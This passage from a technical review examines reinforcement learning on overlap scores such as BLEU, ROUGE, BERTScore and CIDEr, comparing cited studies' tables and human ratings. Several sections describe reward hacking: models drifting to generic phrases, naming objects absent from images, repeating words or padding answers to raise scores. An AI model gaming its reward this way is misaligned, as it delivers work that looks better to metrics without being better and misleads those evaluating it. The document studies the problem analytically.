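| None | 36.37 | 56.30 |
| BLEU | 37.06 | 56.08 |
| BERTScore formula | 36.06 | 55.45 |
| BERTScore formula with one-to-one matching | 37.65 | 57.01 |

The BLEU reward raised all three overlap scores but slightly lowered BLEURT, a learned score that compares meaning. The ordinary BERTScore formula produced the lowest results in the table and on the other two overlap scores. Letting each reference word match only one output word gave the best results on all four scores. The matching rule therefore mattered more than the choice between exact words and vectors.

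The evidence that BERTScore caused repetition is weaker. Jin and Gildea point to one output in which "bacterium" or its plural occurs three times, while the reference has "bacteria" twice, but they did not count repeated words across outputs. The rewards also used T5's lowest-level word vectors instead of vectors from BERT, so the experiment tested the matching rule more than BERTScore as people normally compute it.

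Li and colleagues measured repetition and found that it increased after training on ROUGE-L. They trained the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on requests for long answers. The share of repeated word pairs was 4.69% before training, 4.55% after training on BERTScore and 8.59% after training on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L gives extra credit for repeating a word only if the reference repeats it too, but many common words recur in a long reference. The references may also have contributed, because supervised training on them, without any reward, produced almost as much repetition (8.29%).

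### Translation quality and BLEU

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's translation system, but people did not rate its translations any higher. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained it on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences with the next-token loss. They then added a reward for overlap with the human translation. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a variant that counts all runs of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. They kept the next-token loss, with a small weight.

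BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight training runs. Combining the eight models raised BLEU to 40.35 without the reward and 41.16 with it. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, next-token loss | 40.35 | 4.46 |
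| Neural system, overlap reward added | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. As a rough check, the table shows that ratings rose by 0.59 for 3.35 points of BLEU between the phrase-based system and the first neural one. At that rate, another 0.81 points should have added about 0.14. Assuming the two neural systems' ratings for the same sentence differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error over 500 sentences is about 0.045, so the test should have detected such a rise. A point of BLEU may not correspond to the same change in ratings across such different systems, but the result suggests that the extra BLEU raised ratings less than BLEU gained by building a better system.

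Adjusting the decoder could also produce some of that extra BLEU without the reward. On a development set with plain decoding, the reward raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. After Wu and colleagues adjusted the decoder to discourage short or incomplete translations, the best scores were 31.4 without the reward and 32.2 with it, so the advantage fell by about half. The reward had apparently taught the model to cover the whole source sentence, which is a real improvement, but the adjusted decoder already provided most of it. For English to German, the reward left test BLEU practically unchanged, at 24.60 with it and 24.67 without it. Wu and colleagues doubted that the reward improved real translation quality and left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

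### Overall quality of summaries and long answers

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with a learned reward by using each to select the best of $n$ summaries of Reddit posts sampled from a supervised model. As $n$ increased, the human-judged quality of the selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the learned reward. The experiment involved no training on either score, so the result does not depend on the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

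Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 prompts from three collections: ELI5, questions and answers from Reddit; Alpaca, whose answers come from an older language model; and LongForm, which pairs human-written documents with generated instructions. They compared ROUGE-L with other rewards, including PrefBERT, a learned reward model with 150 million parameters that predicts how people would rate an answer against a reference. GPT-4, which also saw the references, rated the answers to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5.

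| Training | Rating, 3B model | Rated 4 or 5 | Rating, 1.5B model | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 3.59 | 53% | 3.21 | 39% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 41% | 2.62 | 9% |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 48% | 2.47 | 7% |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 71% | 3.74 | 65% |
| Supervised training on the references | 2.59 | 14% | 2.57 | 15% |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered the average rating by 0.22 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Training on PrefBERT with the same prompts and algorithm, GRPO, raised both ratings, so GRPO alone did not cause the fall. The larger model's ROUGE-L reward rose by only about 0.05 during training. GRPO could have contributed to the fall by magnifying small and mostly meaningless differences in ROUGE within a group. Li and colleagues also suspect that the signal was too weak.

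The bottom row suggests that the references were part of the problem, because imitating them lowered the 3B model's rating far more than the ROUGE-L reward did. Li and colleagues describe many ELI5 answers as casual and possibly wrong. The ROUGE-L reward also lowered the smaller model's rating most on ELI5, from 3.61 to 2.66, compared with a fall from 3.44 to 3.04 on Alpaca.

Human ratings are less clear. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each collection, without seeing the models' names. They rated only 3B models and one much larger model. The reported average rating rose slightly with ROUGE-L training, from 3.21 to 3.31, compared with 3.36 for PrefBERT. When they ranked the answers, the ROUGE-L model did almost as well as the PrefBERT model and clearly better than the original model.

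However, PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 cannot be an average of its ratings on the three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), because it is lower than all of them. Averaging the collections with equal weight gives 3.27 for the original model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.55 for PrefBERT. By these figures, ROUGE-L training slightly lowered quality, but with 150 prompts, chance could produce a difference of 0.1 in either direction. The human ratings therefore neither confirm nor refute the fall that GPT-4 found in the 3B model.

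GPT-4's ratings also have a known bias towards long answers. Training the 3B model with another learned reward raised its average answer length from 194 words to 710. GPT-4 rated these answers 3.99, the highest of any 3B model, while the human annotators rated them 2.55. Training with PrefBERT raised the average length only to 258 words, but it also raised the share of answers with formatting such as headings and lists from 29% to 81%. Some of PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L in the GPT-4 ratings may therefore come from length and layout. The fall for the 1.5B model is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but no human ratings exist to confirm it.

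### Generic audio descriptions

Audio descriptions are short narrations that tell blind viewers what is happening on screen between lines of dialogue. In *READ More than What You See*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, to write these descriptions. The main reward was the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L against a human-written description. Smaller rewards encouraged the required format, a length within four words of the reference, and coherence with the preceding descriptions.

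They also used two scores that were not part of the reward. The action score combines how close a description is in meaning to the reference with whether it uses the same verbs. The distinctiveness score measures how often an automatic matcher, given the generated description, can pick out the human description of the same clip from those of neighbouring clips.

With longer training, BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and CIDEr kept rising while action and distinctiveness fell, both with and without the coherence reward. Fang and colleagues show these results as curves and give no numbers in the text. They interpret the results as reward hacking, in which the model increasingly used frequent words and generic phrases that were likely to match a reference.

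The F1 formula supports that interpretation. When the length is nearly fixed, the word that raises the expected score most is the one most likely to be in the reference. A common verb such as "looks" can therefore score higher on average than "squints", even when the character is squinting.

Their comparison of rewards gives exact figures for a related failure. The test set contained 6,520 descriptions from ten films.

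| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-1 | Distinctiveness | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 9.7 | 55.3 | 38.0 |
| Next-token loss | 30.8 | 15.5 | 56.5 | 33.3 |
| ROUGE and format rewards | 37.2 | 24.1 | 57.6 | 28.1 |
| Length reward added | 38.5 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 35.4 |
| Coherence reward added | 40.0 | 22.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 |

Without the length reward, the model wrote short, generic descriptions, which had the highest BLEU-1 in the table and the lowest action score. Adding the length reward lowered BLEU-1 by 2.5 points but raised the action score by 7.3. The complete system beat next-token training on all four measures. Whether training on ROUGE made the descriptions worse depended on the other rewards and on when training stopped.

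The action score is also biased toward long, detailed descriptions, which are more likely to include the right verbs. The untrained model had the highest score because it wrote such descriptions. Part of the drop to 28.1 may therefore reflect shorter text. Length is less likely to explain the decline under longer training, because the length reward was active in those runs.

Fang and colleagues call the ROUGE component an "accuracy reward", but like the action and distinctiveness scores, it compares the output with human descriptions rather than with the film. These scores give no credit for an action that is visible on screen but missing from the reference, and they don't identify invented actions as invented. The experiment therefore shows that the descriptions became less specific, but not whether they became less faithful to the film.

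### Objects that are not in the picture

None of the experiments described so far counted statements that the source does not support. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and the annotators considered factual accuracy among other criteria, but gave each answer a single overall rating. Unsupported statements are easier to count in image captions, because people have labelled the objects in large collections of photographs.

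Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised a measure called CHAIR for this purpose. It finds every mention in a caption of 80 types of object, allowing for synonyms, and checks each one against the labelled objects in the image and the objects in the human captions. An object that appears in neither is a hallucination. CHAIR has two versions:

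$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

The table shows results for five captioning models after next-token training and after self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward. Each arrow points from the next-token result to the self-critical result.

| Model | CIDEr | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ |
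|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |

CIDEr rose for every model. The share of captions naming an absent object rose for three models, stayed level for one and fell for one. It rose most for TopDown, from 8.4% to 13.6%, or about 260 more captions in a test set of 5,000 images. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ rose as well, so the captions did not just mention more objects at the same error rate.

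Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises captions too little for mentioning objects that are not in the image. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a woman talking on a mobile phone. A caption that says so has a CIDEr score of 0.54. Another caption adds that she is sitting on a bench, which is not in the photograph, and scores 0.87. Guessing a likely object can therefore raise a caption's score, just as guessing a weekday can raise the score of a news summary.

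The three models whose hallucination rose all use attention, which lets them focus on parts of the image, and they started with much lower rates than LRCN and FC, which lack it. A possible reason, as in the three-summary example, is that optimisation helps while a model still has many wrong, low-scoring outputs to replace, as weak captioners do. Five models are too few to test this idea.

The size of the effect also depends on how the model selects words. The figures in the table come from beam search, which develops the five most promising partial captions in parallel. When Att2In instead chose the most probable word at each step, its rate after CIDEr training was 10.8% rather than 12.2%. Its beam-search rate after next-token training was also 10.8%, so for that model the increase may come from combining the reward with beam search.

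Rohrbach and colleagues found the opposite effect in a captioner trained to produce captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. Compared with next-token training, this method lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3, but it also reduced the share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image from 10.7% to 8.2%. Earlier human evaluations had found the two sets of captions comparable in quality, so any loss of quality was much smaller than the drop in CIDEr suggested.

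*Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) repeated the comparison without beam search. In UpDown, the same design as TopDown-BB, CIDEr training raised the share of captions that mention objects absent from the image from 10.1% to 11.9%. In AoA, a newer model, that share rose from 9.1% to 9.6%, but $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell from 6.2% to 6.1%. The paper concludes that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more.

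Some of its results are exceptions to that conclusion. When the models also received a list of objects found by a separate detector, CIDEr training lowered UpDown's hallucination rate from 6.4% to 5.9%, though it raised AoA's from 7.1% to 7.8%. The rates moved in the same directions for three further variants of each model, trained on captions with some objects swapped. When a correct list replaced the detector's, CIDEr training lowered UpDown's rate from 4.5% to 3.5% and hardly changed AoA's. Better information about the image lowered hallucination in both models, but it consistently prevented CIDEr training from increasing hallucination only in UpDown.

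## Experiments in which training on overlap scores helped

Chang and colleagues trained general-purpose chat models with BLEU as the reward. An automatic judge scored their best model almost as highly as one trained the same way with a large learned reward model. This is the strongest evidence for overlap rewards so far, but it is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that training on ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's ratings of long answers.

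### BLEU and chatbot users' preferences

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether BLEU gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Other language models wrote reference answers for 889 prompts on which the user had a clear preference. The table shows how often different methods chose the same answer as the user.

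| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by a weak model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Learned reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its results section gives 77.6%. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references is clearly better than choosing by length and not far behind the reward models, whichever figure is correct.

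With a single reference, BLEU's agreement with users depended on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72% with references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but with the weak model's references it was lower than the agreement from simply counting words. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the difference in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78). ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did.

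These figures are more relevant to training than most correlations between overlap and human judgement, because they come from comparing two answers to the same prompt. An agreement of 74.2% corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.48, whereas Kryściński and colleagues found 0.27 between ROUGE-1 and factual consistency. But users voted on overall quality, and the two answers usually came from different chatbots, so they probably differ more than two outputs of one policy would.

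BLEU can reward correct facts when the reference contains them. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the reference's figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18 BLEU, and the other scored 0.10. Part of the difference came from the labels "Ukrainian" and "English", which also matched the reference, so the score reflected instruction following as well as the correct figure.

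### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. People had written 45% of the answers, and language models had written the rest. They had the model they planned to train answer every prompt, and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its BLEU was lowest. They then ran GRPO for one pass over these prompts, with eight outputs per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per output.

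They compared this with several alternatives on the same prompts. One used GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Another used GRPO with random rewards between 0 and 1, to test whether the training procedure alone would help. (A constant reward could not test this, because every output's reward would equal the group's average and GRPO would learn nothing.) They also ran ordinary supervised training on the reference answers.

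The models were the base versions of Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), which had not been trained as chatbots. Llama could hardly respond to chat prompts, so it first had supervised training on the whole pool of 50,000. The table shows average scores on four sets of test prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
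| None (for Llama, only the initial supervised training) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it produced almost 90% of the gain that the learned reward model did, and on Llama it did slightly better than the reward model. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the BLEU gains did not come from the training procedure alone.

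The comparison with supervised training is less favourable. In one pass over the data, GRPO makes 1,250 updates and supervised training only about 156, because each GRPO batch of 32 covers only four prompts, with eight outputs for each. When supervised training also had 1,250 updates, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair. Still, someone with good reference answers can get much the same improvement through supervised training alone.

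Two of the paper's authors also compared answers from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B with answers from the version trained on the reward model. Each read 120 pairs without knowing which model had written which answer. One found the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs. The other did so in 52.5%, and preferred the reward-model version's answer in the remaining 47.5%. In the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two models may well be about equally good, but no one compared the BLEU model with the untrained or supervised versions in this way.

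BLEU training also led Qwen2.5-7B to begin 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that opened few of the untrained model's answers and appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The references therefore can't explain the change. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen. GRPO rewards whole outputs, so an opening that happens to occur in good answers can become more common.

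### Difficult prompts and suitable references

The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B from a starting score of 34.3. It reached 45.3 with the prompts that had the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 with random prompts and 38.8 with prompts of medium difficulty. With the easiest prompts, its score fell slightly to 33.4.

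A likely reason is that a low BLEU often meant the base model had not answered the request. Asked for headlines about a discovery in bio-energy, for example, the base Qwen2.5-7B produced a programming exercise about counting fruit. When only some of the eight outputs for a prompt are on topic, BLEU can easily separate them. On an easy prompt, all eight probably resemble the reference, so GRPO magnifies BLEU differences that come mostly from wording. Training with the learned reward model depended less on prompt selection, giving nearly the same results on prompts chosen for low BLEU as on those the reward model had scored lowest.

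Chang and colleagues also kept the 1,000 difficult prompts and varied the references.

| References | Average score of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt (Tulu 3 and four language models) | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The references from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model, worked almost as well as Claude's. Gemini's produced no real gain, possibly again because of their length. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write no more than 512, so BLEU's brevity penalty would have rewarded it for writing up to the limit. For BLEU training, a reference of suitable length from a weaker model can evidently be more useful than a long one from a better model.

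Across five reference models, Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between how well BLEU agreed with users when it used a model's references and how well training on those references worked. They call this moderately strong, but with only five models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.9.

### Whether the reward causes the gains

The random-reward test addresses an older doubt about whether the reward causes the gains from reinforcement learning in translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-English system with BLEU as the reward, which raised its test BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, they got 30.72.

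Training with a constant reward can make a model's most probable words even more probable, although the expected policy gradient is zero. Suppose a model gives the next word "house" a probability of 0.9. Without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever word was sampled. Nine times out of ten that is "house", which gains a little, and one time out of ten it is another word, and "house" loses a larger amount. These changes cancel over many samples, but training rarely visits the same point in the same sentence more than a few times, so in most places the word that was already most probable gains. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and suspected that it accounted for much of the improvement reported in earlier work.

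They also doubted that the reward could do much more in a realistic amount of training. In a simulation with a vocabulary of about 31,000 tokens, one token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. After 100,000 updates, the best token had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. In their translation system, when the correct token was not the model's first choice, it was outside the top three about half the time. Policy-gradient training would therefore mostly change the order of words that already have similarly high probabilities.

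In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the system had little left to learn because its reinforcement learning used the same data as its initial training. They applied reinforcement learning on the IWSLT14 collection of translated talks to two German-English models, one first trained on those same talks and the other on a different collection, WMT15. The table gives BLEU scores on held-out talks.

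| Further training | Model already trained on the talks | Model trained on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Next-token training on the talks | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares several translations of the same sentence, here five, much as GRPO compares outputs within a group. It raised BLEU by 6.7 points for the model that had not been trained on the talks, but by only about 0.6 for the other model. The constant reward did not raise BLEU for either model, although it increased peakiness more than any other method for the model trained on WMT15. Peakiness therefore cannot explain the gains from the BLEU reward.

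The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues' gain of 0.42 points is about the size that Kiegeland and Kreutzer found for a model that already knew its training data. When the possible gains are this small, side effects can easily look as important as the reward. Subtracting an average from the reward also made a large difference in the second column of the table, because it lets training push the model away from bad outputs as well as towards good ones. But when Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline, their system stopped learning, which they took as further evidence that the reward was not driving the gains.

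Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results show that a model can learn from a BLEU reward, but only as measured by BLEU. They suggest that such training might also reduce hallucinations in unfamiliar kinds of text, because it exposes the model to its own mistakes, though they did not count hallucinations.

### Different overlap scores as rewards

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) compared several overlap scores as rewards. They trained Granite Speech, a model that takes recorded speech and text as input and replies in text, to answer questions about audiobook passages. A language model had written the reference answers. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter version, with all scores multiplied by 100.

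| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Supervised | 40.9 | 65.1 | 49.1 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.9 | 68.6 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.8 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| ROUGE-2 reward | 37.8 | 68.6 | 54.2 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 38.0 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| METEOR reward | 37.7 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

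Training on any of the rewards raised every score above the untrained model's, and each score was highest when it was the reward. Compared with supervised training, training on BLEU lowered no version of ROUGE by as much as a point, while training on ROUGE lowered BLEU by two to three points and METEOR by four to six. Ranzato and colleagues found a similar conflict in 2015, when training a headline-writing model on ROUGE lowered its BLEU score.

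The BLEU reward also improved translation of English speech into German, raising BLEU from 29.1 to 31.5 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 32.5 to 35.1 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Supervised training lowered the larger model's score to 31.6. Without a KL penalty, the 2-billion-parameter model's training diverged, and a strong penalty limited the reward.

Elmakies and colleagues also tried adding the reference to each group of outputs. In principle, this should help when the policy almost never writes a correct answer, since overlap training can only reinforce outputs that are in the group. Adding the reference raised BLEU for translation but lowered it for question answering, perhaps because the model had no earlier training on question answering and the references were too unlike its own answers.

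No one checked whether the answers to the spoken questions were correct. All the scores in the table measure similarity to one language model's answers, so some of the gain may reflect a closer match to that model's phrasing.

An earlier and broader study, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022), did include human ratings. It introduced RL4LMs, a software library for training language models on almost any reward, and tested it on seven tasks, including summarizing news, translating and describing tables. Most of the rewards were overlap scores. The models were small by current standards, with 117 to 220 million parameters.

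Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually gave the best automatic scores. The supervised stage mattered most on two tasks the original model could hardly do: writing a sentence from a list of concepts and describing highlighted cells of a table. Without it, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. The KL penalty made the results worse in these cases because it kept the policy close to the original model, which wrote poor answers.

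Adding PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to supervised training improved the automatic scores. Human raters mostly agreed with those scores, but on two of the five tasks they rated, they preferred the model trained with supervision alone. Ramamurthy and colleagues interpreted this as possible reward hacking that was not reflected in the automatic scores. Their summary results average over many rewards, so they do not show how much of the problem came from overlap scores.

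### Factual accuracy after BLEU training

Chang and colleagues also measured their chat models' factual accuracy with VeriScore. In this method, one language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer, and another compares each claim with Google search results. Precision is the share of claims that the results support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, a typical number of claims for that set of questions, and cannot exceed 1. The VeriScore is the F1 score of precision and recall.

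Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B were tested on 400 questions. Half came from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Another 100 came from LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, and 100 from AskHistorians, a history forum.

| Questions | Measure | Supervised | Learned reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | VeriScore | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| | Precision | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
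| LongFact | VeriScore | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| | Precision | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians | VeriScore | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| | Precision | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets, and the model trained on the learned reward had the lowest. They tied on VeriScore for FreshQA only because the learned-reward model's answers were almost twice as long and so contained more supported claims. BLEU may have worked better because its references contain specific facts, which a wrong date or name doesn't match. The learned reward model scored answers without a reference, so it could detect errors only from its own knowledge.

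Chang and colleagues give no result for Qwen before training, so BLEU training may have made it more accurate or only reduced its accuracy less than the alternatives did. Some differences are also small given the number of questions, such as the one-point difference in precision between BLEU and supervised training on AskHistorians.

VeriScore makes mistakes, as one example in the paper shows. When asked the age of the world's oldest verified living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka but gave different birth dates, and the checker accepted none of the dates. In the BLEU model's answer, the checker rejected the claim that she was alive in October 2023 but accepted that Guinness World Records recognised her as the oldest living person at that time. It also accepted that she "lived through the Great Depression" but, a few lines later, rejected that she "has lived through" it.

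The same example shows how padding can raise the score. The BLEU model added that Tanaka had lived through both world wars and seen technological and social change. The checker accepted most of the 19 claims in this answer and three of the seven in the supervised model's shorter answer, although both got the main fact wrong. VeriScore doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question.

These questions also come without a source text, so the results concern factuality, not faithfulness to a source. A summariser trained on BLEU could still add true details that are not in the article if the reference summaries do the same.

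### Why BLEU helped where ROUGE-L did not

Li and colleagues also used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models, but their ROUGE-L reward lowered the ratings. Chang is an author of both papers. The studies differ in metric, prompts, starting model and references, and neither varied all of these separately.

The choice of metric is probably not the main reason the two studies' results differ, because both also trained on BERTScore and got opposite results. Training on BERTScore lowered the ratings in Li and colleagues' experiment but raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.3 to 44.2 in Chang and colleagues'. ROUGE-L may be a somewhat worse reward than BLEU, since a harmonic mean of the two gave 41.6 with five references, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone. Both scores are still far above the untrained model's.

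Prompt selection explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues trained on all their prompts instead of selecting difficult ones. But Chang and colleagues' model still gained more than half as much from random prompts as from difficult ones, so training without selection would normally produce a smaller improvement rather than a decline.

The starting model is a more likely explanation for the different results. Li and colleagues started with the developer's chat versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions. On Chang and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 39.6, while the base version scored 33.8 after BLEU training. BLEU training therefore improved models that remained weaker than the ones Li and colleagues started with.

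This fits Deutsch and Roth's finding that ROUGE mostly reflects shared topic and grammar, which is enough to distinguish a headline from an exercise about fruit. A chat model rarely makes mistakes that large. Its outputs differ mostly in detail and wording, and overlap is a poor measure of quality there. The same reward can therefore have a clearly positive covariance with quality for a base model and almost none for a chat model. Nearly every prompt may be as unhelpful for training a chat model as Chang and colleagues' easy prompts were.

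The references probably mattered too. Supervised training on Li and colleagues' references did even more harm than the ROUGE-L reward, lowering the 3-billion-parameter model's rating from 3.59 to 2.59, whereas in Chang and colleagues' study it improved every model. Supervised training imitates the references, so its result suggests how quality will change as a policy becomes more like them. In both studies, the overlap reward changed quality in the same direction as supervised training. It seems likely, then, that many of Li and colleagues' references, which included casual Reddit answers, were worse than what the chat model already wrote, although supervised training can also harm a chat model for other reasons, such as too many passes over the data.

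PrefBERT used the same poor references and still raised the ratings, so poor references don't make every reward fail. Unlike ROUGE-L, PrefBERT could give a high score to a good answer worded differently from its reference.

Swapping the references between the two studies would distinguish between these explanations. If training on ROUGE-L or BLEU with Chang and colleagues' references improved the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B, poor references would better explain the earlier decline. If the model still got worse, overlap rewards might mainly help models that have not yet learned to answer the question.

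## Replacing overlap with hand-designed factuality and task rewards

Overlap is a poor reward when outputs differ only in detail, and accuracy often depends on details. Several groups have therefore written rules that check facts more directly, and some of them made text considerably more accurate. But a rule that checks whether statements are correct usually doesn't measure how much information the text contains or whether it answers the question. Policies have raised such rewards by including less information or by copying the source.

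### Entailment

Entailment classifiers can also supply a reward, and in some studies they agreed with human judgements of faithfulness much better than ROUGE did. The effect of the reward depends heavily on which text the summary has to follow from, and Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) chose the human-written reference. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, describe that reward as combining ROUGE, for important content, with an entailment score, for consistency with the reference. Such a reward can penalise "the court granted the appeal", which contradicts the reference, but it still accepts details in the reference that the source doesn't support and penalises correct details that the reference omits.

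Roit and colleagues compared the summary with the article instead, so their reward needs no reference at all. Let $p(y)$ be the classifier's probability that summary $y$ follows from the article, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the policy. The total reward for a finished summary is

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The second term is a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$. Because the reward is a logarithm, the tilting formula for KL-penalised training takes a simple form here:

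$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; p(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Roit and colleagues used $\alpha$ values of 0.1 and 0.2, which give exponents of 9 and 4. If two summaries are equally likely at the start and the classifier gives them probabilities of 1 and 0.5, the first ends up 512 times as likely as the second with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 16 times as likely with an $\alpha$ of 0.2. The formula also suggests why such a policy need not copy from the article. A copied sentence has a $p$ close to 1, but a model trained on XSum, where summaries rarely repeat the article's wording, gives it a very small starting probability.

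For 100 XSum test articles, three raters answered yes or no to each question about each summary. The table shows their answers and the automatic scores for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The two reinforcement learning runs also differ in how randomly the model sampled its summaries during training.

| | Next-token training | Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Human reference |
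|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article supports everything (raters) | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Contains the important points (raters) | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Concise (raters) | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |
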